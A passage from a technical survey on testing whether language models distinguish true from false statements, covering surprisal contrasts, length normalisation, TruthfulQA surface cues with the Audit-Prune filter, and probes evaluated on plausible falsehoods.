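If a rare name lowers both log-probabilities by 3 nats, E doesn't change. They prove that shared errors of this kind cancel, but say that only experiments can show how far word frequency affects both conditions equally.

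They tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, averaging over five wordings of the descriptions. Its AUC was 0.78 in English and averaged 0.69 over all eight languages, compared with 0.73 and 0.64 for ordinary surprisal. Comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" as answers to a direct question did about as well as the new method, at 0.69. The gain over ordinary surprisal is modest, and the new method reached only 0.58 in Hindi, so removing whatever the two conditions share doesn't leave a clean signal of truth. Unlike an exchange, however, the method can score a claim that has no partner.

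### Changing who does what to whom

"Rome destroyed Carthage" is true and "Carthage destroyed Rome" is false, but they contain the same three words, so neither word frequency nor a general association between Rome and Carthage can favour one over the other. Role reversal therefore controls for association in a way that exchanging objects does not. However, it works only for relations in which either participant could take either role. Reversing the Malta statement gives "The capital of Valletta is Malta", which is closer to nonsense than to an ordinary false statement.

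Most research on role reversal uses invented events, which are plausible or implausible rather than true or false. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, took sentences from earlier experiments on human readers, such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress served during dinner yesterday". The implausible version reverses the roles to "which waitress the customer served". They subtracted the surprisal of "served" in the plausible sentence, in bits, from its surprisal in the implausible one.

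The waitress and the customer are both people. This matters because earlier tests included sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher", to which a model could assign a low probability just because buyers are usually people. Lee, Nair and Feldman note that the models in *Event knowledge in large language models* distinguished plausible events from implausible ones only when one participant was animate and the other inanimate.

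They compared three kinds of change, using seven models from the GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa families, all of which date from 2018 or 2019:

| Change | Pairs | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the participants | 120 | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served |
| Replace one participant | 120 | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired |
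| Change the verb form | 96 | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring |

Swapping the participants in a sentence raised surprisal less than replacing one of them, and had no clear effect in the smallest GPT-2. Replacing a participant changes which words occur together, while swapping changes only the participants' roles, so the models probably relied heavily on associations between particular words.

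Changing the verb form had by far the largest effect, but this comparison is the least well controlled. The critical verb ends in "-ed" in the plausible sentence and "-ing" in the implausible one. Probes trained on the models' activations over the verb classified these pairs almost perfectly, but they could have done so by recognising the ending, without any information about who devours what. Even when the sentences in a pair differ by only one word, a probe can tell them apart without detecting plausibility if that word changes in the same way in every pair.

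In the smallest GPT-2, information about the roles was available inside the model but had little effect on the probability of the verb, so the weak result for swapped participants doesn't mean that the models had mixed up the roles. Lee, Nair and Feldman also examined attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on the others, and picked out the head that linked verbs most strongly to their subjects. It gave the subject about 0.53 of the verb's attention and the object about 0.18, in both plausible and implausible sentences.

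Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found something similar in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared activations for sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", "The author saved the lawyer" and "The author was saved by the lawyer". The similarity between activations depended on the grammatical construction, not on who saved whom, whereas people's similarity judgements reflected the roles. Some attention heads nevertheless captured the roles reliably. If "Carthage destroyed Rome" were no more surprising to one of these models than "Rome destroyed Carthage", that would be weak evidence that the model hadn't stored the fact. Much larger models may behave differently.

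### Mass splitting

Even a perfect exchange leaves a problem caused by the number of possible wrong answers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among N wrong ones. Each wrong answer then has a probability of 0.5/N, so when N is 2 or more, the right answer is more probable than any wrong answer it is paired with. This can happen without any preference for truth, because the model may only be reproducing a training text that is right half the time and wrong in several different ways the other half.

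With N = 4 possible wrong answers, each has a probability of 0.125 and a surprisal of 2.08 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for the right answer. The gap is 1.39 nats, or log 4, and pair accuracy is 100%. In general the gap is log N, so it would be 4.6 nats with 100 wrong answers, although the model would still produce a wrong answer half the time.

The right answer doesn't even need half the probability. If it has probability p and the wrong answers share the rest equally, it wins whenever

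p > (1 − p)/N, which simplifies to p > 1/(N + 1)

If four wrong answers are equally likely, the model assigns the right answer a higher probability than each of them whenever the right answer's probability, p, is above 0.2. A model that gave the right capital a probability of 0.21 would therefore have a pair accuracy of 100%, but would be wrong 79% of the time when it sampled an answer.

Krestnikov's remedy is to compare the right answer with all the wrong ones together, using the aggregate share:

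share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + ... + P(false_N)]

For N = 4 this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, and the result is the same for any other N because the probabilities of the wrong answers always add up to 0.5. For the model with p = 0.21, the share is 0.21. Krestnikov also trained models on deliberately contradictory text, and pairwise measures greatly overstated those models' preference for correct answers.

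The four-cell contrast can't replace the aggregate share. Suppose a model gives each country's right capital a probability of 0.5 and each of four wrong ones 0.125. The wrong answers include "Brasília" for Malta and "Valletta" for Brazil. The contrast is then 2 × log 4, or about 2.8 nats, even though right and wrong answers have equal total probability for both countries. The exchange cancels differences between the names themselves, but it doesn't cancel the fit term, which reflects how probable each name is after a particular prefix. Splitting the probability among several wrong answers changes that term.

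Computing the share requires a list of all the wrong answers, which is possible for capitals but not for most statements in ordinary prose. Leaving some out makes the share too high. The calculation also requires each answer's full probability, not an average per token. The surface form competition that Katz describes can also split a right answer's probability among its spellings, so for Brazil the numerator should probably include "Brasilia" without the accent.

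If the right answer's share of the probability is above 0.5, that shows a preference for truth only if right and wrong answers were equally common in training. If there were K wrong statements for every right one, a model that copied these frequencies would give the right answer a share of 1/(K + 1), or 0.2 for K = 4. For a model trained on web text, nobody knows K for most facts, so the share can't show whether the right answer gets more probability than its frequency in training would explain.

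### Analysing the pairs

Each pair gives a gap, the surprisal of the false statement minus that of the true one. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive gap, so it shows how consistent an effect is but ignores the size of the gaps. The mean difference is the average gap, which a few extreme pairs can dominate. For example, gaps of +1, +1, +1 and −12 give a pair accuracy of 75% but a mean difference of −2.25. It is sensible to report both measures and to look at the individual gaps when they point in opposite directions.

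A statistical test should use the gaps instead of treating the true and false statements as two separate groups. Hu and colleagues predicted that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a grammatical pair would rise and fall together, because the sentences have almost the same message, and confirmed this with 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The statements in a true-false pair share a prefix, so their total surprisals should also be correlated. This makes the gaps less variable. If the surprisals of true and false statements have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of the gap is

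σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

For example, if both standard deviations are 4 nats and the correlation is 0.9, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.8 nats. Treating the statements as unrelated would give 5.7 nats, which could hide a real difference.

Krestnikov uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of the gaps but limits the influence of extreme ones. Suppose five gaps are +0.5, −1, +3, +4 and +6. The test ranks them from 1 to 5 by size, ignoring the signs, and adds the ranks of the negative ones. The only negative gap, −1, has rank 2, so the total is 2. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, all 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely, and three of them would give a total of 2 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 3/32, or 0.09. A sign test, which uses only the number of positive gaps, gives 6/32, or 0.19.

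Surprisal can do well on pairs and still fail as a lie detector, because a detector usually has to judge a statement that has no partner. Hu and colleagues predicted and confirmed that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not paired. In GPT-2, the correct "The moons emerge" has a higher surprisal than the incorrect "The moon emerge", since people usually write about one moon. A true statement about an obscure subject can likewise be more surprising than a false one about a famous subject, so the AUC over all statements is a better guide to practical detection than pair accuracy.

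The last choice is what to count as an independent observation. Suppose a researcher tests 50 facts with 10 wordings each, which makes 500 pairs. A model that has stored a fact will probably get most of its wordings right, so the 500 results are not independent. With m wordings per fact and a correlation r between their results, n pairs carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. If r is 0.8, the 500 pairs are worth about 61. For a pair accuracy of 80%, the standard error is then about 5 percentage points instead of 1.8.

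Resampling by fact accounts for this without an estimate of r. The researcher draws 50 facts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and includes all ten pairs for each fact drawn. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Krestnikov does this with 5,000 resamples of mathematical problems. In an exchange, the researcher draws blocks of two facts, because the statements about Malta and Brazil use the same two names.

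The same principle applies when training a probe or choosing a threshold. Lee, Nair and Feldman kept both sentences of a pair together in either the training or the test data, so that a probe couldn't match a verb in one sentence to the same verb in its partner. The choice of names, objects and places can also change scores, even though it shouldn't affect the right answers. When Ivanova and colleagues filled their templates with five different sets of these, the scores of two models varied by 0.07 between versions. If two models tested on only one set differ by that much, the difference may come from the choice of set alone.

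## Statement length as a source of false results

A statement's surprisal depends partly on how many tokens it has. Length affects the sum of the token surprisals differently from their average, but either score can make a true statement look false when the matched false statement has a different length.

### Sums and averages

A token's surprisal is never negative, so each new token either raises a statement's total surprisal or leaves it unchanged. A new token lowers the average surprisal per token if it is less surprising than the average so far.

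As an invented example, suppose a model gives the five tokens of "The capital of Ghana is" a total surprisal of 15 nats. The true ending, "Accra", is one token with a surprisal of 2 nats. The false ending, "Ouagadougou" (the capital of Burkina Faso), is four tokens with surprisals of 6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 nats. The last three are low because hardly any other word begins the same way. A third statement extends the true statement by six tokens, at 1 nat each.

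| Statement | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Ghana is Accra (true) | 6 | 17.0 | 2.83 |
| The capital of Ghana is Ouagadougou (false) | 9 | 21.4 | 2.38 |
| The capital of Ghana is Accra, on the Gulf of Guinea (true) | 12 | 23.0 | 1.92 |

Of the first two statements, the true one has the lower total surprise because "Accra" is about 80 times as probable as "Ouagadougou", but the false one has the lower average because three of its tokens are almost certain once the name has begun. The third statement is also true, but its total surprise is higher than the false statement's because it is longer.

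Averaging surprise over all the tokens in a sentence reduced the effect of the wrong word in the Malta sentences. This reduction is greater in longer sentences. In a 30-token sentence, a wrong word that added 4.4 nats to the total would add only about 0.15 nats to the average.

Later tokens are also more predictable in much longer texts. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that tokens near the end of a response have higher log-probabilities than those near the beginning, so longer responses have higher averages.

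The probability of a word can also depend on how many tokens it is split into. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, compared strings that had just made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that had just missed, which should otherwise be similar. Being one token instead of two raised a string's log-probability by about 1 nat in models with 850 million parameters, and by up to 2.88 nats in models with fewer than 100 million. A name that the tokenizer splits therefore tends to have a higher total surprisal, but usually a lower average per token, for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, a name with a surprisal of 4 as one token might have a total of 5 as two tokens, which averages 2.5.

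### Other ways to normalise

According to *Surface Form Competition* (2021), dividing by length became standard in multiple-choice tests because it improved scores. That is a weak reason to use it in a test of truth, where length itself may improve the score.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes two alternatives to dividing by the number of tokens. One is to divide by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer and, for English text, is close to the number of letters. "Accra" then has 2/5 = 0.40 nats per letter and "Ouagadougou" has 6.4/11 = 0.58, which is the right order. But if the total for "Ouagadougou" were 4 nats instead of 6.4, it would have 0.36 nats per letter and the order would be wrong again.

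The other alternative is pointwise mutual information, which compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", an estimate of how probable the answer is in general. The answer's length affects both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels.

Linguists use a score called SLOR, which corrects for word frequency and length together:

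SLOR = [log P(sentence) − Σ log P(word)] / number of words

Here P(word) is the word's overall frequency, regardless of context. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes SLOR as effective at filtering out the effects of length and word frequency when predicting whether people find a sentence well formed. SLOR still divides by the number of words, so, like any average, it dilutes the effect of a single wrong word.

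None of these formulas is reliably better than the others. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested mutual information and division by length on models that answer questions about images. Both corrections helped when the right answer was the shorter option and hurt when it was the longer one, so the average gain was small or negative.

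The choice of normalisation can greatly affect results. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models in two ways and got largely reversed rankings. One setup used raw sums and the other divided by the number of characters. The setups also differed in question format and method of combining results, so normalisation may explain only part of the reversal.

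A good design can make normalisation unnecessary. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, specifies no normalisation for yes-or-no questions, since both answers are single tokens, or for a test in which the scored words are identical and only the text before them varies. Exchanging objects between two facts has a similar advantage if the researcher sums surprisal over tokens, because the extra surprisal of a long name is part of the object term and cancels. Averaging over whole statements makes the cancellation inexact, because it divides the same prefix term by different token counts.

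### Length controls and their limits

Scoring only the critical word removes the effect of the rest of the statement's length. The critical word's own length still matters, as with a long name such as "Ouagadougou". This control also doesn't work for pairs that differ in several places, as most pairs of answers to open questions do.

The two statements need to match in number of tokens, not just words. Ueda, Mita and Komachi's *Minimal-pair Paradigmデータセットにおけるトークン長バイアスの分析と改善* found that unequal token counts caused a bias across languages and datasets in pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and that matching the counts reduced it. Models split words differently, so the researcher has to redo the matching for each tokenizer. The models may then be tested on different sets of pairs, which makes their scores hard to compare. Keeping only the pairs that match under every tokenizer solves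 this but leaves fewer pairs. Even with equal counts, the later tokens of the name in one statement may be far easier to predict than those of the name in the other.

A length-only baseline stayed near chance in the experiments by Shi and colleagues but did better in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which used answer length to detect a Llama model's wrong answers on three sets of questions. Another language model judged which answers were wrong. The mean AUC was 0.671 for length, 0.678 for a detector called eRank and 0.784 for perplexity. A score that beats the length baseline may still owe part of its success to length, because comparing the two doesn't remove length's effect on the score.

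Restricting the analysis to pairs of equal length removes the length difference but can exclude most of the pairs. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, false completions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, which pushed the correct answer's share below 50%. Using a length-matched subset moved it back towards 50%. In his test on Wikipedia paragraphs, however, only 1% of the pairs had equal lengths.

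Regression keeps all the pairs and estimates the effect of length instead:

gap = a + b × (extra tokens in the false statement) + error

The term a is the estimated gap between a true and a false statement of equal length. Suppose false statements with zero, two and four extra tokens have average gaps of 3, 5 and 7 nats. Then b is 1 nat per token and a is 3 nats. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) studies how acceptable people find anomalous sentences and uses SLOR as a control variable in this way.

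This equation assumes that every extra token adds the same amount, which is only roughly true. Separating the effects of truth and length also requires pairs with different length gaps. If every false statement had three more tokens than its true match and the average surprise gap were 6 nats, then a = 6 with b = 0 would fit as well as a = 0 with b = 2.

### TruthfulQA without the questions

Some widely used benchmarks have this kind of problem, because their true and false answers differ in form. The best-known case is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which has 817 questions in 38 categories such as health and law. Its false answers reflect popular misconceptions. One version is a multiple-choice test with one correct answer and several incorrect ones.

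In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that one can often find the correct answer to a multiple-choice TruthfulQA question without seeing the question. Several incorrect options may be paraphrases of each other. If "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" are both options for what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, neither can be the only correct answer. An option unlike the others is also often the correct one. A simple decision tree based on these two rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. Their program, which used a language model to apply the rules, reached about two thirds.

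*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* responded with a version of the benchmark that has only two options per question. Each incorrect answer was chosen by hand and kept similar to the correct one in format and length where possible. The paper also argues that old results are probably still valid. If models had been exploiting the extra options, the strong ones should have done better on the original version, but nearly all models did better on the new one.

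This is fairly weak evidence, because guessing gives 50% with two options and only about 20% with five, so a model could exploit paraphrases and still do better with two. A better reason to trust some of the old results is that the original method computed the log-probability of each answer separately, so the model never had the other options in its context and couldn't compare them. These scores avoid the odd-one-out problem, but length and wording can still affect them.

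### Six surface features

Limiting the test to two options didn't make their wording alike. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six features of each answer in the new version:

- whether it opens with a negation such as "no"
- its number of negation words
- the rate of hedging words such as "probably"
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
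- the share of its words that are distinct

The classifier was a logistic regression with no access to the questions and no information about the world. The data had 790 pairs of answers, and both answers in a pair were always in the same set, either training or test. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUC of 0.715.

Length contributes little here. True answers have 9.4 words on average and false ones 8.6, and removing word count as a feature lowers accuracy only to 68.4%. Most of the difference comes from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and 0 false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592.

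Namjoo and colleagues caution that this isn't purely a flaw, since a negative answer is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. Even so, a detector that responded only to the word "nothing" would still seem to recognise truth to some extent.

On HaluEval QA, a set of correct and hallucinated answers to questions, the six features reach an AUC of 0.973, mainly because of answer length. Hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the word count and the two other features related to it, the AUC fell to 0.544. Turner and Kurzeja had already found that labelling every answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated was right 93.3% of the time.

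Summed surprisal would probably do very well on HaluEval QA for the same reason. If every word had a surprisal of 3 nats, the average hallucinated answer would total 34 nats and the average correct one 7, purely because of their lengths. HaluBench, another benchmark, has the same problem because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. The classifier's AUC on those examples is 0.971.

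Other datasets are less affected. The AUC is 0.591 on SNLI and 0.578 on FEVER, both used in the surprisal experiments above. These values are slightly above the chance level of 0.5, so wording could account for a small part of any result on these datasets.

### The Audit-Prune algorithm

Namjoo and colleagues also wrote a program, Audit-Prune, that removes pairs until the six features no longer separate true from false answers well. The researcher first chooses the highest acceptable AUC, which they set at 0.53. For each pair i, the program calculates how strongly the pair supports the pattern that the classifier exploits:

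b_i = Σ |β_f| × |Δz_{i,f}|, summed only over features where the pair follows the overall pattern

Δz_{i,f} is the difference in feature f between the pair's true and false answers, in standard deviations, and β_f is the classifier's weight on that feature. A pair follows the overall pattern on a feature if its difference has the same sign as the average difference in the dataset.

For example, suppose true answers generally have more negations and more words, and the classifier weights negations at 0.8 and words at 0.3. A pair whose true answer is 2 standard deviations higher in negations but 1 lower in words scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The word count adds nothing because it goes against the pattern. A pair with differences of +0.5 in negations and +1 in words scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. The program would remove the first pair sooner.

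It then works as follows:

1. Remove the pair with the highest score.
2. Refit the classifier on the remaining pairs and recalculate the AUC and all the scores.
3. Repeat until the AUC is at or below the limit.
4. Go through the removed pairs again and put back any that keep the AUC within the limit, until no more will fit.

Refitting matters because each removal changes the pattern. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. Step 4 recovered 89 pairs. The final set, TruthfulQA-476, has 476 of the 790 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. AFLite, a more general filter that removes pairs easily classified from a text encoder's activations, left an AUC of 0.603 with the same number of pairs.

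The remaining 0.528 is slightly above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.503 to 0.557. It is probably too low, because the program selected the pairs using the same measure. A low value rules out only differences that these six features can detect in the answers alone. A study of surprisal would benefit from adding the token count under each model's tokenizer, since the word count is only a rough substitute.

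### Effects on models and probes

Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models by their accuracy on the full benchmark and again on the pruned one. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.915. Random subsets of 476 pairs gave 0.961 on average, and 8% of them gave a lower correlation than the pruned set. Pruning therefore changed the ranking little more than removing pairs at random. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and much larger models could behave differently.

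The surface features had a stronger effect on classifiers trained to recognise truth from models' activations. To test this, the team used a language model to write 131 new pairs with the usual surface features reversed. In one pair, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A classifier that relied on negation, hedging and length would choose the false answer.

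A classifier on Llama-3.2-3B trained on the full TruthfulQA had an accuracy of 26.7% on these pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on the pruned set raised it to 45.0%. Accuracy rose significantly for five of the nine models tested, in one case from 42.7% to 63.4%. On another 131 pairs, written without regard to the cues, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine models.

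The result for Llama is good evidence that the classifier had learned the wording of true answers, since a classifier that had learned nothing would score about 50%. Pruning reduced the reliance on wording but didn't produce a good truth detector. The reversed pairs are somewhat unnatural. An automatic check flagged 40 of 111 because the rewriting had changed the false claim, and the team kept these after checking that the true and false labels were still correct.

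### What pruning costs

The most obvious drawback is lower precision. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points with 790 pairs to 2.1 with 476.

A more serious problem is that the program doesn't remove pairs evenly across subjects:

| Category | Pairs kept | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1 | 10 |
| Nutrition | 3 | 16 |
| Superstitions | 6 | 22 |
| Health | 31 | 55 |
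| Misconceptions | 78 | 100 |
| Advertising | 12 | 13 |
| Misinformation | 6 | 6 |

The superstitions category probably loses so many pairs because the right answer is often that nothing happens, and the program targets that wording. A model that wrongly endorsed superstitions would lose fewer points on the pruned set than on the full one. The similar rankings don't rule this out, because a model's accuracy in one category can change a lot without changing its overall rank. Giving the remaining pairs more weight can't fully restore the balance between categories, because the score for politics would depend on a single question.

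A researcher could instead rewrite the answers or add pairs in which the false answer is the negative one. This would keep all the subjects, but someone would have to check the truth of every new statement. Pruning avoids this because it keeps only pairs people have already checked.

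## Obvious falsehoods, plausible falsehoods and surprising truths

A model could give the false statement "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" a low probability just because words about flying rarely occur near "zebra", without having stored anything about how zebras move. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is also false, but Sydney is Australia's largest city and the two names often appear together. Association therefore favours the statement, and only the specific fact that the capital is Canberra counts against it.

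A dataset full of obvious falsehoods, such as statements about flying zebras, will exaggerate how well a model detects falsehood. The gap in surprisal will be large because the weak association between the words adds to any effect of the stored fact. The task is also easier for a probe, which can use any activations that reflect whether the words in a sentence belong together. Matching the statements for length and word frequency doesn't solve this, because "flying" and "walking" are both common words of similar length, but only "walking" goes with "zebra".

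### Impossible events and unlikely events

Research on invented events indicates how much obviousness matters. *Event knowledge in large language models* tested five models, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023), on pairs of sentences with the roles reversed. In some pairs, the reversal made the event impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", and in others it made the event merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". The models' pair accuracy averaged 96% on the impossible events and 78% on the unlikely ones, compared with 100% and 95% for people's plausibility ratings.

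The same study tested a much simpler program that uses word co-occurrence statistics to score how well an event's participants fit the verb. It got 90% of the impossible pairs right but only 49% of the unlikely ones, which is no better than guessing. A high score on impossible events is therefore only weak evidence that a model uses more than word associations.

Probes showed a similar difference. For impossible events, probes of the models' late layers were as accurate as a classifier that used people's plausibility ratings. For unlikely events, probes were generally less accurate than the classifier.

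Buyers are usually people, which explains only part of the difference. In another set of pairs, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", a person acts on a thing in both sentences, and the less plausible one is unlikely but not impossible. The models averaged 89% on these pairs, between the other two results.

### Wrong words that fit the topic

Association can also make a false statement less surprising. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, measured surprisal on sentences from three earlier experiments with human readers. One begins "The commuter drove to work in her". The expected ending is "car". The two wrong endings, "brakes" and "poetry", both make the sentence nonsensical, but "brakes" is related to "car".

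Across eight models and three sets of sentences, the related wrong words had significantly lower surprisal than the unrelated ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was BERT on the set that includes the commuter. Human brain responses also show a weaker sign of processing difficulty for related wrong words than for unrelated ones. In a test of truth, the size of a surprisal gap therefore depends heavily on which wrong answer the researcher chooses.

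A later study tested whether this effect can outweigh the difference between possible and impossible events. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, used sentences with five possible endings, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The first three describe possible events, although only "doctor" is typical. "Medication" and "stamp" describe impossible ones, but "medication" fits the topic. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on about 150 English pairs of each type:

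| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 98% |
| patient (atypical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 97% |
| patient (atypical, related) | medication (related) | 79% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 79% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 31% |

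In the last row, the model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability in more than two thirds of the pairs. None of the dozens of open models in the study scored above 43% on this comparison in English or above 50% in Mandarin. Size didn't help in a family of ten models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The larger ones improved on the other comparisons during training, but not on this one. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that companies now sell.

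Relatedness doesn't fully explain these results. In the "patient"–"medication" and "guest"–"stamp" rows, the two endings are about equally related to the topic, so a model that used only relatedness would score about 50%. Llama scored 79% on both. But all the impossible sentences put a thing in a role that requires a living being, so a simple association between "discovered by the" and words for people could also explain these scores.

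The text before a statement can create an association of its own. *When Context Misleads* (June 2026), the Dutch study mentioned earlier, used short stories in which someone does something "again". In one version, Megan ate a yellow pear but did not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again ate an apple", which is incoherent because she hadn't eaten an apple before. In another version, both fruits in the earlier sentence are pears. The ending is just as incoherent, but the word "apple" is new.

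All ten models gave "apple" a lower surprisal when the story had already mentioned an apple, even though Megan didn't eat that apple. This illusion of coherence also affects human readers. For the two models the study compared with eye-tracking data, higher surprisal went with longer looking times.

As in the Wikidata tests, copying alone could explain the models' results. Copying would still affect a test of truth, because a false statement such as "The capital of Malta is Brasília" will probably become less surprising if the text before it mentions Brasília for any reason.

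The study also trained a probe on the activations of a Dutch version of GPT-2 to distinguish four versions of each story. The probe reached 72% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The 72% is probably too high, because it is the best test result from 40 training rounds. Most of the probe's errors confused the misleading version with the two coherent ones, so the misleading word affected the probe as well as surprisal.

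### Choosing falsehoods by perplexity

The zebra sentence comes from a dataset that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023, along with a probe for detecting false statements. They made most of the false statements by replacing part of a true one with a random alternative. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues reproduced the original results, then built a version of the dataset with more plausible falsehoods.

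They used the tested model itself to choose the falsehoods, so each model got its own dataset. For a template such as "[city] is a city in [country]", the procedure is:

1. Fill in the template with every country in the dataset. This gives one true statement and many false candidates.
2. Calculate the model's perplexity for each one.
3. Discard the fact unless the true statement is among the 10% with the lowest perplexity. This is meant to remove facts that the model hasn't stored.
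4. Keep only the false candidates c that satisfy PP(c) < (1 + β) × PP(true), where PP is perplexity and β is 0.1.
5. Draw one of these at random, with a preference for low perplexity.

For example, suppose there are 100 countries and "Valletta is a city in Malta" has a perplexity of 20. Among the false candidates, Italy has a perplexity of 15, Spain 21 and Greece 23, and the rest are higher, up to 115. The true statement has the second-lowest perplexity, so it passes the filter. The limit for false candidates is 1.1 × 20 = 22, which leaves Italy and Spain.

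Step 5 draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to a score of e^(−n), where n is the candidate's perplexity rescaled so that the lowest of all the candidates is 0 and the highest is 1. Italy gets e^0 = 1. Spain gets n = (21 − 15)/(115 − 15) = 0.06 and a score of 0.94, so the program would choose Italy 51% of the time and Spain 49%. The preference for low perplexity is weak here and can never exceed a factor of e, or about 2.7. The (1 + β) rule in step 4 has most of the influence on which candidate is chosen. When there are many candidates, the program also cuts the list to the ten best and then drops the least probable of those.

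This rule allows a false statement's surprisal to exceed the true one's by at most log 1.1 = 0.095 nats per token, which is less than one nat in total if each statement has ten tokens. The rule sets no lower limit on the false statement's perplexity, and the chosen falsehoods often had lower perplexity than the true statements.

The filter in step 3 is less convincing. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models gave some endings low perplexity whatever the subject. If "India" is one of these endings, "[city] is a city in India" could pass the filter for an Indian city the model has no information about. The filter would then partly select facts with common answers. Prompting the model for the country would be a better check of whether it has stored the fact.

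### What happened to probe accuracy

The probe is a small neural network that reads the activations over a statement's last token. Servedio and colleagues trained it on all the topics except one and tested it on the remaining one. The table gives its accuracy on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, the layer with the best results:

| Topic | Original falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods, also used in training |
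|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 91.7% | 89.4% | 93.0% |
| Inventions | 88.5% | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| Elements | 70.1% | 68.0% | 66.2% |
| Animals | 78.8% | 58.4% | 63.2% |
| Companies | 86.7% | 77.7% | 82.7% |
| Average | 83.2% | 74.5% | 76.9% |

The first two columns show results for the probe trained on the original dataset. Making the test falsehoods more plausible lowered its average accuracy by about nine percentage points. For OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, accuracy at the best layer fell from about 72% to 65%.

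The largest drop was for animals, as one would expect if the probe had been rejecting statements about flying zebras by association. However, the new animal set has only 116 sentences, so the standard error is between four and five points. The averages may also understate the effect of obviousness, because the new dataset was filtered to leave out many facts that the model may not have stored. If the filter worked at all, it should have made the test easier.

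The probe kept most of its accuracy, and low perplexity can't explain this, because the new falsehoods were often less perplexing than the truths. The probe hadn't simply learned the reverse rule, that higher perplexity means true, because the version trained on the original dataset reached 74.5% without ever seeing the new falsehoods. This is fairly good evidence that the activations contain information about these statements that their perplexity doesn't show.

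A second experiment used falsehoods the models had produced themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model a subset of the quiz questions in TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, and a separate model, GPT-4o mini, marked the answers as right or wrong. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged only 56% to 59% accuracy (guessing would give about 50%), and adjusting the threshold didn't improve their accuracy.

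This result is discouraging because a practical detector would have to find the errors that a model makes naturally. But it doesn't show that plausibility was the cause. A model that answers a question correctly half the time may have stored the fact only weakly, or it may be guessing between two answers. The probe would then have little to detect, however plausible the wrong answers were. The answers also vary more than sentences from a template, which makes them harder to classify regardless of plausibility.

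### Plausible falsehoods in a specialist subject

Researchers can also write plausible falsehoods directly. In 2026, Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, took 235 claims from 11 journal articles on syntax and paired each with a false version. Language models had drafted the false versions without using words like "not", and the researchers reviewed them. One true claim is "In Warlpiri, all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject", and its false partner has "ergative" in place of "absolutive". (These are two grammatical cases, and Warlpiri is an Australian language.)

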